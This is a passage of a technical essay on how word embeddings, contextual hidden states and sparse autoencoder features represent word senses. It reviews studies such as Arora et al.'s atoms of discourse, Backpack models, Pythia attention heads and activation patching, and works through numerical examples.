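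The merged-word results in the revised paper cannot show which rule is right. For any ratio up to 100 to 1, the two rules predict vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.92 to each other, so an observed similarity of 0.91 is compatible with both. The early experiments give better evidence that the merged word's vector is a weighted sum of the two original vectors, because they did not assume particular weights. In those experiments, the merged word's vector had an average cosine of 0.97 with the plane through the two originals. These vectors are therefore probably weighted sums, but it is much less certain that the weights are plain frequencies.

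*On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) found that the squared length of a static sense vector is proportional to the logarithm of the sense's frequency. A frequent sense can therefore dominate a mixture because it has both a larger weight and a longer vector.

### From one sum to 2,000 atoms

Knowing that v_bank is a weighted sum is not enough to identify the vectors that were added. In two dimensions, for example, if v_bank is (0.9, 0.1), it could be 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1), 0.5 × (1, 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0), or any of infinitely many other sums. Knowing the correct weights would not be enough either, since many pairs of vectors fit any given weights.

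The theorem holds however we divide a word's occurrences into two groups, not only when we divide them by sense. The linearity comes from averaging, and the proof doesn't depend on the groups having different meanings. For example, if we divide the uses of "bank" into those in British texts and those in American texts, v_bank is a weighted sum of a British vector and an American one.

Something else has to pick out the senses, and Arora and colleagues use the rest of the vocabulary. The garment sense of "tie" occurs in the same contexts as "shoe" and "jacket". A vector for the topic of clothing should therefore have a large inner product with all three, and it can stand in for the unknown vector of the garment sense. The researchers look for a limited stock of such topic vectors, which they call atoms of discourse, from which they can assemble every word in the vocabulary:

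v_w = α_w,1 A₁ + α_w,2 A₂ + … + α_w,m A_m + error

Each word may have at most k nonzero weights. The method, called sparse coding, alternates between choosing the best atoms for each word and adjusting the atoms to reduce total squared error. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to apply the same idea to hidden states.

The researchers used 2,000 atoms and allowed five per word. With a vocabulary of 68,430 words, an average atom has to serve up to about 170 of them. This is what rules out arbitrary decompositions: a British-English component of "bank" would only earn an atom if many other words needed it too. (Some might, so the method does not guarantee that the atoms will be about meaning.)

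Five runs from different starting points gave similar but not identical atoms. About two-thirds of the atoms from one run had a near-duplicate in the others. Merging the runs and discarding unstable or meaningless atoms left 2,095.

### The atoms of "bank"

For a single word, the procedure takes its 300 numbers and finds the combination of at most five atoms that comes closest to them. One can then interpret each atom by looking at the words nearest to it. The first version of the paper gives these for "bank":

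| Atom | Some of the nearest words | Plausible sense of "bank"? |
|---|---|---|
| 599 | hsbc, citibank, banking | Lender |
| 1308 | believe, why, understand | No |
| 209 | river, tributary, watershed | Riverside |
| 1653 | masjid, chowk, bazar | No |
| 1050 | occult, freemasonry, esoteric | No |

The method found both main senses of "bank" without labels, but three of the five atoms do not correspond to any sense of the word. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last one or two atoms are often mistakes. Someone trying to learn the senses of an unfamiliar word from its atoms could not easily discard the wrong ones, because that requires already knowing what the word means.

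Atom 209 corresponds to the topic in which the riverside sense of "bank" occurs, not quite to the sense itself. Its nearest words are about river systems in general, and the same atom could help to represent "delta" or "upstream". The lender and building senses of "bank" occur in much the same topics, which may be why the list has only one atom for both.

The number of atoms assigned to a word doesn't show how many senses it has, because the researchers set a limit of five for every word. They also suggest having a person look through a word's 20 closest atoms, which usually reveals senses missing from the first five. The method worked better for nouns than for other parts of speech. About 10% of the original atoms had no meaningful interpretation. Some of these grouped the user names of Wikipedia editors, and others grouped the surnames of people named Albert.

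### A lineup test

To compare the method with people, the researchers devised a test that works like a police lineup. The test uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet, and describes each sense by eight related words. For the tool sense of "axe", these include "handle", "cutting" and "wood". The algorithm is given a word and 20 of these descriptions, some for senses of that word and the rest for senses of other words, and must identify the ones that belong to the word.

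In results from 2016, 63% of the senses the algorithm picked were correct, and it found 70% of the correct ones. Random picks would be right about 18% of the time, since an average of 3.5 of the 20 senses were correct. Graduate students who spoke English natively scored between 75% and 90% on the two measures. Non-native speakers with seven to ten years of English did about as well as the algorithm.

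This is a good result for a method that uses only word vectors. But the test is easier than it sounds, because the wrong answers are random senses of other words. A test-taker can reject the tool sense of "axe" as a meaning of "bank" knowing only that banks and axes come up in different contexts. The test-taker never has to tell two senses of the same word apart, since both are correct answers.

Word-sense induction, which groups a word's occurrences by sense without labeled examples, is a more direct test. Arora and colleagues report that their method is competitive on standard benchmarks with earlier approaches that learn a separate vector for each sense. So the task does not require separate vectors, at least at the level of performance those approaches had reached.

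### Sense mixture is not feature superposition

Arora and colleagues write that senses "reside in linear superposition" within a word vector, and the literature on neural networks has adopted their work as a precursor. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion of superposition partly to this paper. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the atoms of "tie" as an example of superposition in real systems. The shared word hides several differences:

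| | Sense mixture | Feature superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What the sum contains | Vectors for the senses of one word | Directions for different features |
| What it combines | All of the word's occurrences in the training text | Features active in the same input |
| Do the parts apply together? | Rarely, as an occurrence usually has one sense | Yes |
| More parts than dimensions? | Not required | Yes, by definition |
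| Nearly perpendicular parts? | Not required | Usually, to limit interference |

A word with two senses would have a mixed vector even in a space with a million dimensions, because the method stores only one vector per word. Finding that a word vector mixes senses is therefore no evidence for premise 2 of the argument from vectors to senses, that there are more features than dimensions.

Sense vectors can be added whether or not they are perpendicular, but they are harder to recover from the sum when they point in similar directions. If the lender sense had the vector (1, 0) and the building sense (0.8, 0.6), weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give (0.94, 0.18), even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Arora and colleagues found that topics look alike to people when their inner product is above 0.85 and quite different when it is below 0.5. Sparse coding should therefore work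 better for homonyms, whose senses occur in unrelated topics, than for words with closely related senses.

The atoms have the same form as feature superposition, with topics as the features. There are 2,000 of these directions in a 300-dimensional space, and each word uses at most five. This supports the view that word vectors can be described as feature superposition. It is weaker evidence that there are really 2,000 topics, because the researchers chose that number in advance.

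Svozil explains that the coefficients in a quantum superposition are complex numbers whose relative phases can change the probabilities of later measurements. By contrast, the weights in a sense mixture are nonnegative real numbers without phases, and no measurement makes the word take on one of its senses.

### Storing several vectors per word

An alternative to taking a mixed vector apart is to give each sense its own vector. *Making Sense of Word Embeddings* (2017) gives the example of "table", whose single vector has neighbors related to both furniture and data. Its method groups related words into clusters and averages the vectors in each cluster, which gives "table" one vector near furniture and another near data.

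Trask, Michalak and Liu (2015), in *SENSE2VEC*, used labels instead of clusters. They ran a part-of-speech tagger over the text and trained a separate vector for each combination of word and tag. With a single vector, the nearest neighbors of "apple" were all related to technology. With separate vectors, the proper noun was close to "microsoft" and the common noun to "pear" and "peach". These vectors reduced a parser's errors by more than 8% on average across six languages.

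But parts of speech are a poor substitute for senses. Trask and colleagues say their part-of-speech labels separate all three uses of "bank" (noun, proper noun and verb). The nearest neighbors of all three vectors are financial. The riverside sense is a common noun, like the lender sense, so the two still share a vector.

A more recent design takes its vectors from a language model. In *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Kollias and colleagues (2025) clustered the last-layer hidden states of each token and usually kept only the cluster centers. The hidden states for "novel" formed one cluster for works of fiction, one for things that are new, and one for graphic and visual novels.

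They then replaced every last-layer hidden state with the best-matching of ten stored vectors for its token. For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on 16 classification tasks fell from 71.6% to 68.8%. Accuracy fell further on some tasks, including from 88.0% to 78.4% on one about banking queries. Ten vectors per token evidently preserve most of the information needed for these tasks. But choosing among the ten still requires running the full model on the context, and every token gets ten vectors whether it has one sense or many. The graphic novels example also shows that a cluster can be a common kind of use within a single sense.

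### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built the idea of several fixed vectors into the language model itself. A Backpack stores 16 vectors for each vocabulary entry, which its designers call sense vectors. These never change with context. A transformer reads the text and computes only the weights with which to add them up:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

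Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is the ℓ-th sense vector of the word at position j, and the weights α are non-negative. The sum oᵢ directly determines the probabilities of the next token. Each sense vector therefore pushes the prediction toward the same words in every text, with a strength that depends on its weight.

This makes the vectors unusually easy to read and edit. For stereotypically gendered professions such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense vector 10 carried the stereotype. To measure the bias, Hewitt and colleagues took sentences about such professions and divided the probability that the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", came next by the probability of the other. Setting the profession's vector 10 to zero lowered the average ratio from 4.3 to 2.9, where 1 would mean no bias.

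A Backpack needs more parameters to match a transformer's predictions. With 170 million parameters, it predicted text about as well as a transformer with 124 million, but scored lower on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). The extra vectors clearly improve prediction. In smaller models with shorter training, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one vector per word to 26.0 with 16, and to 24.1 with 64.

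Few words have close to 64 senses, so the improvement must come from other distinctions. Vector 12 favors words related to the given word, vector 3 favors likely continuations, and vector 14 favors typical objects of a verb. These roles are largely the same across the vocabulary, probably because a single network generates all the vectors. "Science" has separate vectors that favor "fiction", "religion", "settled" and "experiments", but a dictionary would not list these as four senses.

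One Backpack vector can also combine different dictionary senses. The continuations in vector 3 of "interest" include both "rate" (the financial sense) and "groups" (the sense of a common concern). The vector is useful without separating these senses because both words often follow "interest".

Each word's vectors are numbered from 1 to 16, and the weights for each number add up to one across all the words in the text so far. The weights on a single word's 16 vectors do not have to add up to one, so "bank" can contribute many of its vectors at once, along with those of "river" earlier in the sentence. Context may still favor the vectors that suit one meaning, but it need not single out one meaning.

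Hewitt and colleagues conclude that sense vectors encode what is useful for prediction and are not like word senses. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026), which adapts an English Backpack to four other languages, keeps the name "senses" but describes them as continuous representations, not discrete categories. So even a model that could use a separate vector for each sense, and weight those vectors by context, did not learn to divide words as a dictionary does.

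### Reading a static vector as one sense

A static vector can reasonably stand for one sense if the word has only one, or if one sense is much more frequent than the rest. *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps* (2018) uses this to find a word's most common sense, assuming that more frequent senses have vectors closer to the word's own. In the example with perpendicular sense vectors, a sense with 90% of the occurrences has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the word vector under the frequency rule and 0.89 under the logarithmic rule.

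A list of nearest neighbors is a quick way to check which sense dominates a word's vector, but it can't show that the other senses are missing. In the single-vector model of Trask and colleagues, the six nearest neighbors of "bank" were all financial. The vector could still have a small riverside component, and sparse coding did find one in vectors trained on Wikipedia. Which sense dominates also depends on the training text, so training on canoeing guides would produce a different vector for "bank".

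Even a strongly dominant sense describes the word type, not every occurrence. If nine in ten uses of "bank" in a corpus are about lenders, reading the vector as "lender" is a fair summary of the corpus but is wrong for the remaining tenth of uses.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the embedding matrix of a large language model, since Arora and colleagues studied vectors fitted directly to co-occurrences. There is some reason to expect a similarity, because a transformer's output layer uses the same formula as the random-walk model, with the last hidden state in place of the topic, and GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output. Hewitt and colleagues found that the rows of this matrix in the largest GPT-2 matched human judgments of word similarity slightly better than word2vec did on one standard test (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.44). But that test compares whole words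 and does not measure whether a row is a sum of senses. A transformer could also use the row for "bank" mainly to identify the word and compute the meaning in later layers, in which case it could distinguish lenders from riversides even if neither sense were readable in the row.

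## The vector for one occurrence of a word

The word "bank" has the same static embedding in every sentence, but its hidden states usually differ depending on whether it means a lender or a riverside. They also differ between two sentences in which it means a lender. Premise 5 holds only if part of the difference between hidden states corresponds to the word's sense.

### How "marinated" changes "lamb"

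The word "lamb" means meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". Training may have produced an attention head in the first layer whose matrices make the query of a noun match the keys of the modifiers before it. If so, "marinated" or "friendly" gets a high weight, and its value vector makes up much of what the head adds at "lamb".

Suppose that the weight on the modifier is 0.76 in both sentences, and that the weights on the other words are also the same. What those other words contribute is then identical, and after this head the two vectors for "lamb" differ by

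0.76 × (v_marinated − v_friendly)

This is a difference between two modifiers. With the same weights, "marinated pork" and "friendly pork" would differ by the same amount. To represent the lamb as meat, the model still has to combine the modifier with the noun, which a later MLP block can do.

The figure of 0.76 comes from a real attention head. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the heads that bring in such cues, using sentences from the RAW-C dataset. Each target word appears in four sentences, two for each of two senses, which makes six pairs. People rated how related the two uses in each pair were, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same sense). Rivière and Trott used only the 504 pairs with ambiguous nouns, because in RAW-C the cue for a noun always comes just before it. The cue for a verb comes afterward, as in "broke the promise", so a left-to-right model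 cannot use it at the verb.

They tested nine models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences, they calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two vectors for the noun. They fitted a straight line to predict the human ratings from these distances and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the line accounts for. In each model's best layer, R² was 0.15 with 14 million parameters, 0.524 with 410 million and 0.598 with 6.9 billion. The 6.9-billion-parameter model came close to the human benchmark of 0.64, and the largest model did slightly worse.

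R² rose sharply early in training, at about the same time as the attention that certain heads paid to the modifier. In the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 attended to the modifier especially strongly. Head 2 gave it an average weight of 0.76, which was 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. But when Rivière and Trott changed the sentences to phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 mostly attended to "of". It seems to attend to the previous word, which was the cue in the original sentences. Head 1 still attended to "friendly". When the cue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", almost entirely different heads attended to it. The model with 410 million parameters had several heads that attended to the cue in all of these versions.

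To test whether the heads matter, Rivière and Trott replaced the heads' query and key matrices with zeros, so that their attention no longer depended on the words. In the smallest model, this lowered R² by about 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, a difference of about a fifth of the original R². In the larger model, disabling six heads lowered R² by only 0.001 more than disabling comparable heads did, and had no measurable extra effect in the best layer. That model has 384 heads, so others can probably compensate for the disabled ones.

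The result for the smallest model is good evidence that attention to the modifier helps to produce distances that match human judgments, but it does not show that these heads are specialized for ambiguity. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads would treat an unambiguous noun, as in "marinated pork", in the same way. If they do, they are better described as linking nouns to their modifiers. The location of such heads also varies. Across nine copies of the smallest model trained from different random weights, the head with the most attention to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

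### Similar vectors for different senses

The low R² of the smallest model could mean that its vectors contain little information about senses, or just that cosine distance measures this information badly. A simple example shows how large the second effect can be. Let *f* be a vector of length 1 for the word form "bank", and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be vectors of length 1 for the lender and riverside senses. All three are perpendicular. The two hidden states are

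h₁ = 3f + s₁

h₂ = 3f + s₂

The inner product of h₁ and h₂ is 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.9, which makes them nearly the same by this measure. But their inner products with the direction *s*₁ − *s*₂ are 1 and −1, respectively, so a linear readout that uses only the sign separates the senses perfectly. If the word form had a strength of 10 instead of 3, the cosine similarity would rise to 0.99 and the readout would not change.

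Cosine similarity can also rank a pair with different senses above a pair with the same sense. Suppose each hidden state also contains a vector of length 2 for the sentence's topic, perpendicular to everything else. Two lenders in sentences on different topics then have a similarity of 10/14, or 0.71, while a lender and a riverside in sentences on the same topic have 13/14, or 0.93. The readout still gets every sense right. This may partly explain why *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* found that models misrepresented senses when the surrounding sentences were similar.

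In real models, the shared part includes more than the word form. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older model without attention. In almost every layer, the vectors for all words pointed in broadly similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Two randomly chosen words in GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, layer 12. A similarity of 0.9 between two uses of "bank" would therefore be above the average for random words in layer 5 but below it in layer 12.

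Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity of random words in the same layer. If two uses of a word have a similarity of 0.95 and random words have a similarity of 0.99, the corrected value is −0.04, so context has changed the word's vector a great deal. After this correction, uses of the same word were less similar in later layers in all three models. Less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors lay along any single direction, so one fixed vector would be a poor replacement for them.

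The most variable words included "the", "of" and "to". Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts matters more than its number of senses, and that the models do not simply assign each use one of a finite set of sense vectors. Dictionaries list many uses of "of" and "to", which might explain why they vary so much, but "the" is harder to explain this way. The second conclusion rules out a model with exactly one vector for "bank" as a lender, but not one in which the vectors for lenders vary widely and all contain *s*₁.

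### Sense clusters in BERT

Two other studies from 2019 found such regions in BERT. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, used the simplest method available. They stored the vectors for thousands of occurrences that people had labeled with senses. To classify a new occurrence of a word, they found the stored vector of that word with the highest cosine similarity and copied its label. These are the scores on two standard tests, with the score for always choosing the most frequent sense in the last row:

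| Vectors from | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.1 | 78.6 |
| ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Flair | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Most frequent sense | 54.8 | 59.0 |

BERT's scores were better than any published before, even though nobody had trained it to distinguish senses. But the method depends on many labeled examples. These two tests came with at least 11 training examples per word and sense on average. On a test with fine-grained senses and no training set of its own, the same method scored 59.8, while the best existing system scored 71.4. With few examples, the nearest vector may come from a sentence that is similar in some way other than the word's sense.

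Wiedemann and colleagues also plotted the vectors for six senses of "bank" in two dimensions. The points for Flair were scattered, those for ELMo were slightly better separated, and those for BERT formed clear clusters for some senses. The clusters were not round, which is a problem for a method that relies on distance alone. A trained classifier can learn to use only the directions that matter, as the readout does in the example above.

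*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) plotted the vectors for "die" in 1,000 sentences and found three well-separated clusters for different meanings. Within one cluster, the vectors were arranged roughly by the number of people dying. So a cluster can match a dictionary sense and still contain finer distinctions that dictionaries don't list. Plots like this are weaker evidence than the classification scores, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

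Because BERT can also use the words after "bank", its clusters are only weak evidence about left-to-right models.

### Apart in the middle layers, closer at the end

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* followed left-to-right models layer by layer. The researchers compared uses of homonyms such as "bank", and of words whose meaning has expanded over time, such as "mouse" for an animal and a computer device. They kept only pairs for which the model predicted different next words, which left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 pairs of the other kind, depending on the model. These are the cosine distances between the two vectors for homonyms (means for GPT-2, medians for the others):

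| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the vectors differed most in the middle layers and then became more similar again. The words with an expanded meaning showed almost the same pattern, with distances of 0.064, 0.188 and 0.153 in GPT-2.

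The researchers also used the logit lens to turn each hidden state into a prediction of the next word. They compared the two predictions using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and has no upper limit. In GPT-2 the divergence rose from 2.08 in early layers to 10.70 in middle layers and 16.45 in late layers. The other two models also had their largest values in late layers. The paper concludes that the predictions differ most in the layers where the vectors differ least. Its figures do not quite support this, because the distances between vectors in late layers are at least as large as in early layers in all three models, and smaller only than in middle layers.

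Two uses of a word can have similar vectors and still lead to different predictions. If late layers add the same vector to both, their cosine similarity rises but the difference between them stays the same. In the example with *f*, *s*₁ and *s*₂, adding a shared perpendicular vector of length 4 raises the similarity from 0.9 to 0.96 and leaves the readouts at 1 and −1.

A shared addition in the late layers is plausible because, as *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) points out, all of a model's layers work toward a set of scores for possible next words. Both kinds of "bank" are nouns, and many of the same words can follow them, such as "is", "and" or "was". Their late vectors may have the prediction of these words in common. Two uses with the same sense can also have different late vectors, because the likely next words can differ. For example, "governor" is more likely after "central bank"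 than after "went to the bank".

Anisotropy is another possible cause. The study reports distances without Ethayarajh's correction for it. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter, because other work found that anisotropy in left-to-right models is greatest in the middle layers, where it would make distances look smaller. But Ethayarajh found that anisotropy in GPT-2 rises steeply from layer 8 to the last layer, which is where the two uses seem to converge. At least for GPT-2, some of the convergence may be common to all words.

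The KL values also need caution. A value of 16.45 means words one context makes likely are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other. Real predictions after a word like "bank" are rarely so extreme, and the study required a divergence of only 0.5 to include a pair. The description of the method mentions multiplying hidden states by the unembedding matrix, but not the rescaling that a model does first. Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, so skipping this step would exaggerate the differences in later layers. For example, if two contexts give two words scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the divergence is 0.46. Making both hidden states ten times as long raises the divergence to 10 without changing their cosine similarity. The predictions may well diverge most in the last layers, but these figures are probably not a good measure of how much.

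### When the cue comes after the word

A more basic problem is that the words that reveal the sense may come after the ambiguous word. The study measured the vectors at the ambiguous word, and later words cannot affect those vectors. Two texts that are identical up to and including "bank" therefore give identical vectors for "bank" in every layer, even if later words reveal different senses.

Some of the study's sentence pairs differ only after the ambiguous word, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", or "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing". At "pen" and "cast", the distance between the vectors and the divergence between the predictions must therefore both be zero. Yet all three models passed the check for different predictions on these pairs, so the check presumably used a later position. Including such pairs can only lower the average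 distance.

Some pairs of sentences could produce different vectors for the same word for reasons other than its sense. One such pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The first "bank" has only "The" before it, so nothing in its vector can come from "river" or "muddy". The second has six words before it, which suggest a lender at most weakly. The two vectors differ mainly because only the first "bank" is near the start of its sentence.

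The researchers tested one alternative explanation by comparing the distances for homonyms in Llama with those for words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The homonym distances were much larger, 0.546 against 0.223 in the middle layers. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, whereas the homonym sentences share little except the homonym. A more informative comparison would use "bank" to mean a lender in two unrelated sentences. If those two vectors also moved apart and then closer together, the pattern would have little to do with ambiguity.

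For the second experiment the researchers swapped vectors between contexts, a method known as activation patching. They ran the model on one sentence, replaced the hidden state at the ambiguous word with the one from the other sentence, and let the remaining layers continue. The sentences for this experiment are better. Most have the cue before the word, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". (An example in the description of the method, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", would not work, because swapping two identical vectors changes nothing.) The table gives the share of the ten likeliest next words that matched the context the vector came from, for homonyms:

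| Model | Swap in early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The late figures would be high for almost any two vectors, though the paper treats them as proof that the vectors still carry the distinction between senses. After the last layer, the prediction at a position depends only on the vector at that position, so replacing the vector replaces the prediction too. (The predictions must be those made at the ambiguous word itself, because a swap after the last layer could not affect any other position.) Swapping the vectors for two uses of the word that both mean a lender, or for two uses of "the", would give the same result.

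After a swap in the middle layers, the remaining layers can still use the original words before "bank" and could in principle restore the original prediction, but they mostly do not. By the middle of the network, the vector at the word already contains most of the information from the context that the model needs to predict what comes next. Some of that information may be about grammar. In the pair "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards", "arm" is first a noun and then a verb, which leads to different continuations even without any difference in topic. Pairs of nouns, such as the two kinds of "bank", would better test whether the model uses the sense.

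In a third experiment, the researchers set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing it in the early layers removed nearly all of the distance between the two uses in later layers. In Llama, zeroing it removed at most about 14% of the distance in any group of layers, although the difference between the predictions almost disappeared. The researchers could not explain this with the models' architectures. The Llama result is another reason not to assume that the distance between two vectors reflects how well a model distinguishes two meanings.

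The model can still work out a word's meaning when the cue comes after the word. In "The bank was muddy", it can do so at "muddy", where it has access to both words. The information about the sense of "bank" is then in the vector for "muddy" rather than the vector for "bank".

### How well current models tell senses apart

Current models are very good at choosing a word's sense, whatever their vectors look like. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 ambiguous words in context. For each word, the model had to pick the correct sense from all of the word's WordNet senses. The best model was right 95.6% of the time, and several others were close to 95%. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored about 83% on an earlier version of the test. On 400 questions from that version, a human expert scored 91% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%.

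To make the new test, Philippov and colleagues used models to find 363 suspicious labels, which three professional lexicographers then reviewed. The lexicographers changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions. Only labels that conflicted with models' answers could change, which favors models of the same kind. But the changed labels make up about 4% of the test, so this effect cannot explain most of the improvement. On the 363 questions, the lexicographers agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

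These scores show that models can use context to distinguish senses, including quite similar ones. But they are weak evidence about the vector for one occurrence, because the model processes the whole sentence and every definition before it answers, and it can combine information from all of these positions.

A smaller model from the same project provides more direct evidence. Glite LENS, a bi-encoder with 298 million parameters, computes one vector for the occurrence and one for each definition, then picks the definition whose vector matches best. It scored 87.4% on the test before the corrections. A single vector can therefore contain enough information to choose among fine-grained senses most of the time. But Philippov and colleagues trained this model for the task, using sense labels from a much larger model. A model trained only to predict the next word depends less on having the same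 information in one vector.

Models do worse when they have to compare two uses of a word without a list of its senses. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked six open models, all well behind the current best, whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. For 20 words with clearly different senses, the models averaged 78.5% accuracy when they explained their reasoning first, which rose to 84.9% with a list of the possible senses. Their accuracy was 92.7% when they picked the sense of a single use from the list. For senses that are closer together, accuracy on the comparison was 66.8% without a list and 71.4% with one.

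Many of the errors came from distinctions that were too fine. In one example, a model classified "club" as having different meanings for a social club and an administrative body, whereas both were organized groups under the human label. The list helps partly because it shows which differences count. Comparing two hidden states raises the same problem, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 does not show whether two uses differ enough to be two senses.

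### Occurrences with both senses at once

Each occurrence discussed so far had one sense, even if the model had not yet determined which. In image generators, one occurrence can produce two senses at once. When a prompt contains "bat", the model sometimes draws an animal and a baseball bat in the same picture. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, suggest that the vector for "bat" is a sum of both meanings. Unlike a text model, which has to pick one word in the end, an image generator can draw everything that its input contains.

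They tested this on Stable Diffusion, which uses a transformer called CLIP to turn a prompt into vectors. First they averaged the vectors for two unrelated prompts, such as "elephant" and "snow". For pairs that had worked at least once, 41.5% of the images showed both things, 55.2% showed only one and 3.3% showed neither. But the average of "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal, perhaps because the two concepts have similar vectors. A sum of two meanings can therefore produce a picture of both, at least if the meanings are different enough.

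Next they looked for the two meanings in the vector for "bat". They compared prompts that left the sense open, such as "a bat in a box", with prompts that settled it, such as "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", and derived one direction for each sense. They then removed the vector's components along these two directions and added a component for the sense they wanted. The model drew the chosen kind of bat, which shows that the directions influence which sense appears in the picture.

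This is weaker evidence that the original vector was a sum of both senses, because the edit itself adds the sense that the model then draws. In the paper, the vectors from ambiguous prompts usually had negative inner products with both sense directions, but a sum of the two senses should have positive ones. Zero may be the wrong baseline, though, since a vector shared by all uses of "bat" could shift both values downward. In some pictures, the second bat could also come from other words in the prompt. One prompt was "a baseball bat inside a spooky cave", and a cave is a likely place for the animal.

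CLIP's text encoder also processes text from left to right. In "a bat laying on the grass", the vector for "bat" can depend only on "a" and "bat", which don't indicate which sense is meant. A model may also favor the wrong sense until it processes more of the text, as GPT-2 did with "a bank of earth".

A vector that is ambiguous between two senses is easy to misread. Suppose the hidden state for "bank" is 3*f* + 0.5*s*₁ + 0.5*s*₂. Its cosine similarity is about 0.97 with both the vector for a lender and the vector for a riverside, which is higher than their similarity to each other. The readout along *s*₁ − *s*₂ is 0, the same as for 3*f*, which contains no information about either sense. Reading *s*₁ and *s*₂ separately distinguishes the two vectors, because both values are 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. A probe that learns only to separate lenders from riversides need not learn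 this distinction, and it will assign even an ambiguous "bank" to one sense or the other.

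## Sparse autoencoder features as word senses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, whereas a probe needs labeled examples of both senses of "bank" to separate them. If one of the SAE's features were active only when "bank" meant a lender, it would be the best candidate so far for a vector that encodes a word sense.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers collect hidden states, or other activations, from one place in a language model and train a second network to reproduce them. It first turns each vector h into a code z, then turns the code back into an approximation of h:

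z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, takes the inner product of the input with each row of W_enc, which has one row per feature. A negative constant in b_enc can suppress weak readings caused by interference. The code z contains the strengths of all the features, most of which should be zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. These columns form the dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than h has dimensions.

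Training minimizes the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are fixed at length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. Some newer SAEs control sparsity differently. TopK keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero.

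Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the design of sparse autoencoders follows from the superposition hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a network that has to rebuild hidden states from a few directions might find the directions the model uses, much as sparse coding found the atoms of discourse.

But the loss contains only an error and a penalty, and neither has anything to do with word senses. Suppose again that the hidden states for the two kinds of "bank" are 3*f* + *s*₁ and 3*f* + *s*₂, where *f* stands for the word form and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the lender and riverside senses. Here are three ways to build a dictionary for them:

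| Features in the dictionary | Code for the lender | Code for the riverside | Squared error | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0 | 4 |
| One for each whole vector | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| One for their average | 3.08 | 3.08 | 0.5 | 3.08 |

The dictionary with one feature for each whole vector has a lower penalty than the one with separate parts and reconstructs both vectors just as well. However, the parts can be reused, since *s*₁ could also help to represent "loan", so they may be better when the dictionary is small. The average ignores the difference between the senses, but its error is only 5% of each vector's squared length. The dictionary that training produces depends on the dictionary's size, on λ and on the rest of the vocabulary.

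### A test with two uses of one word

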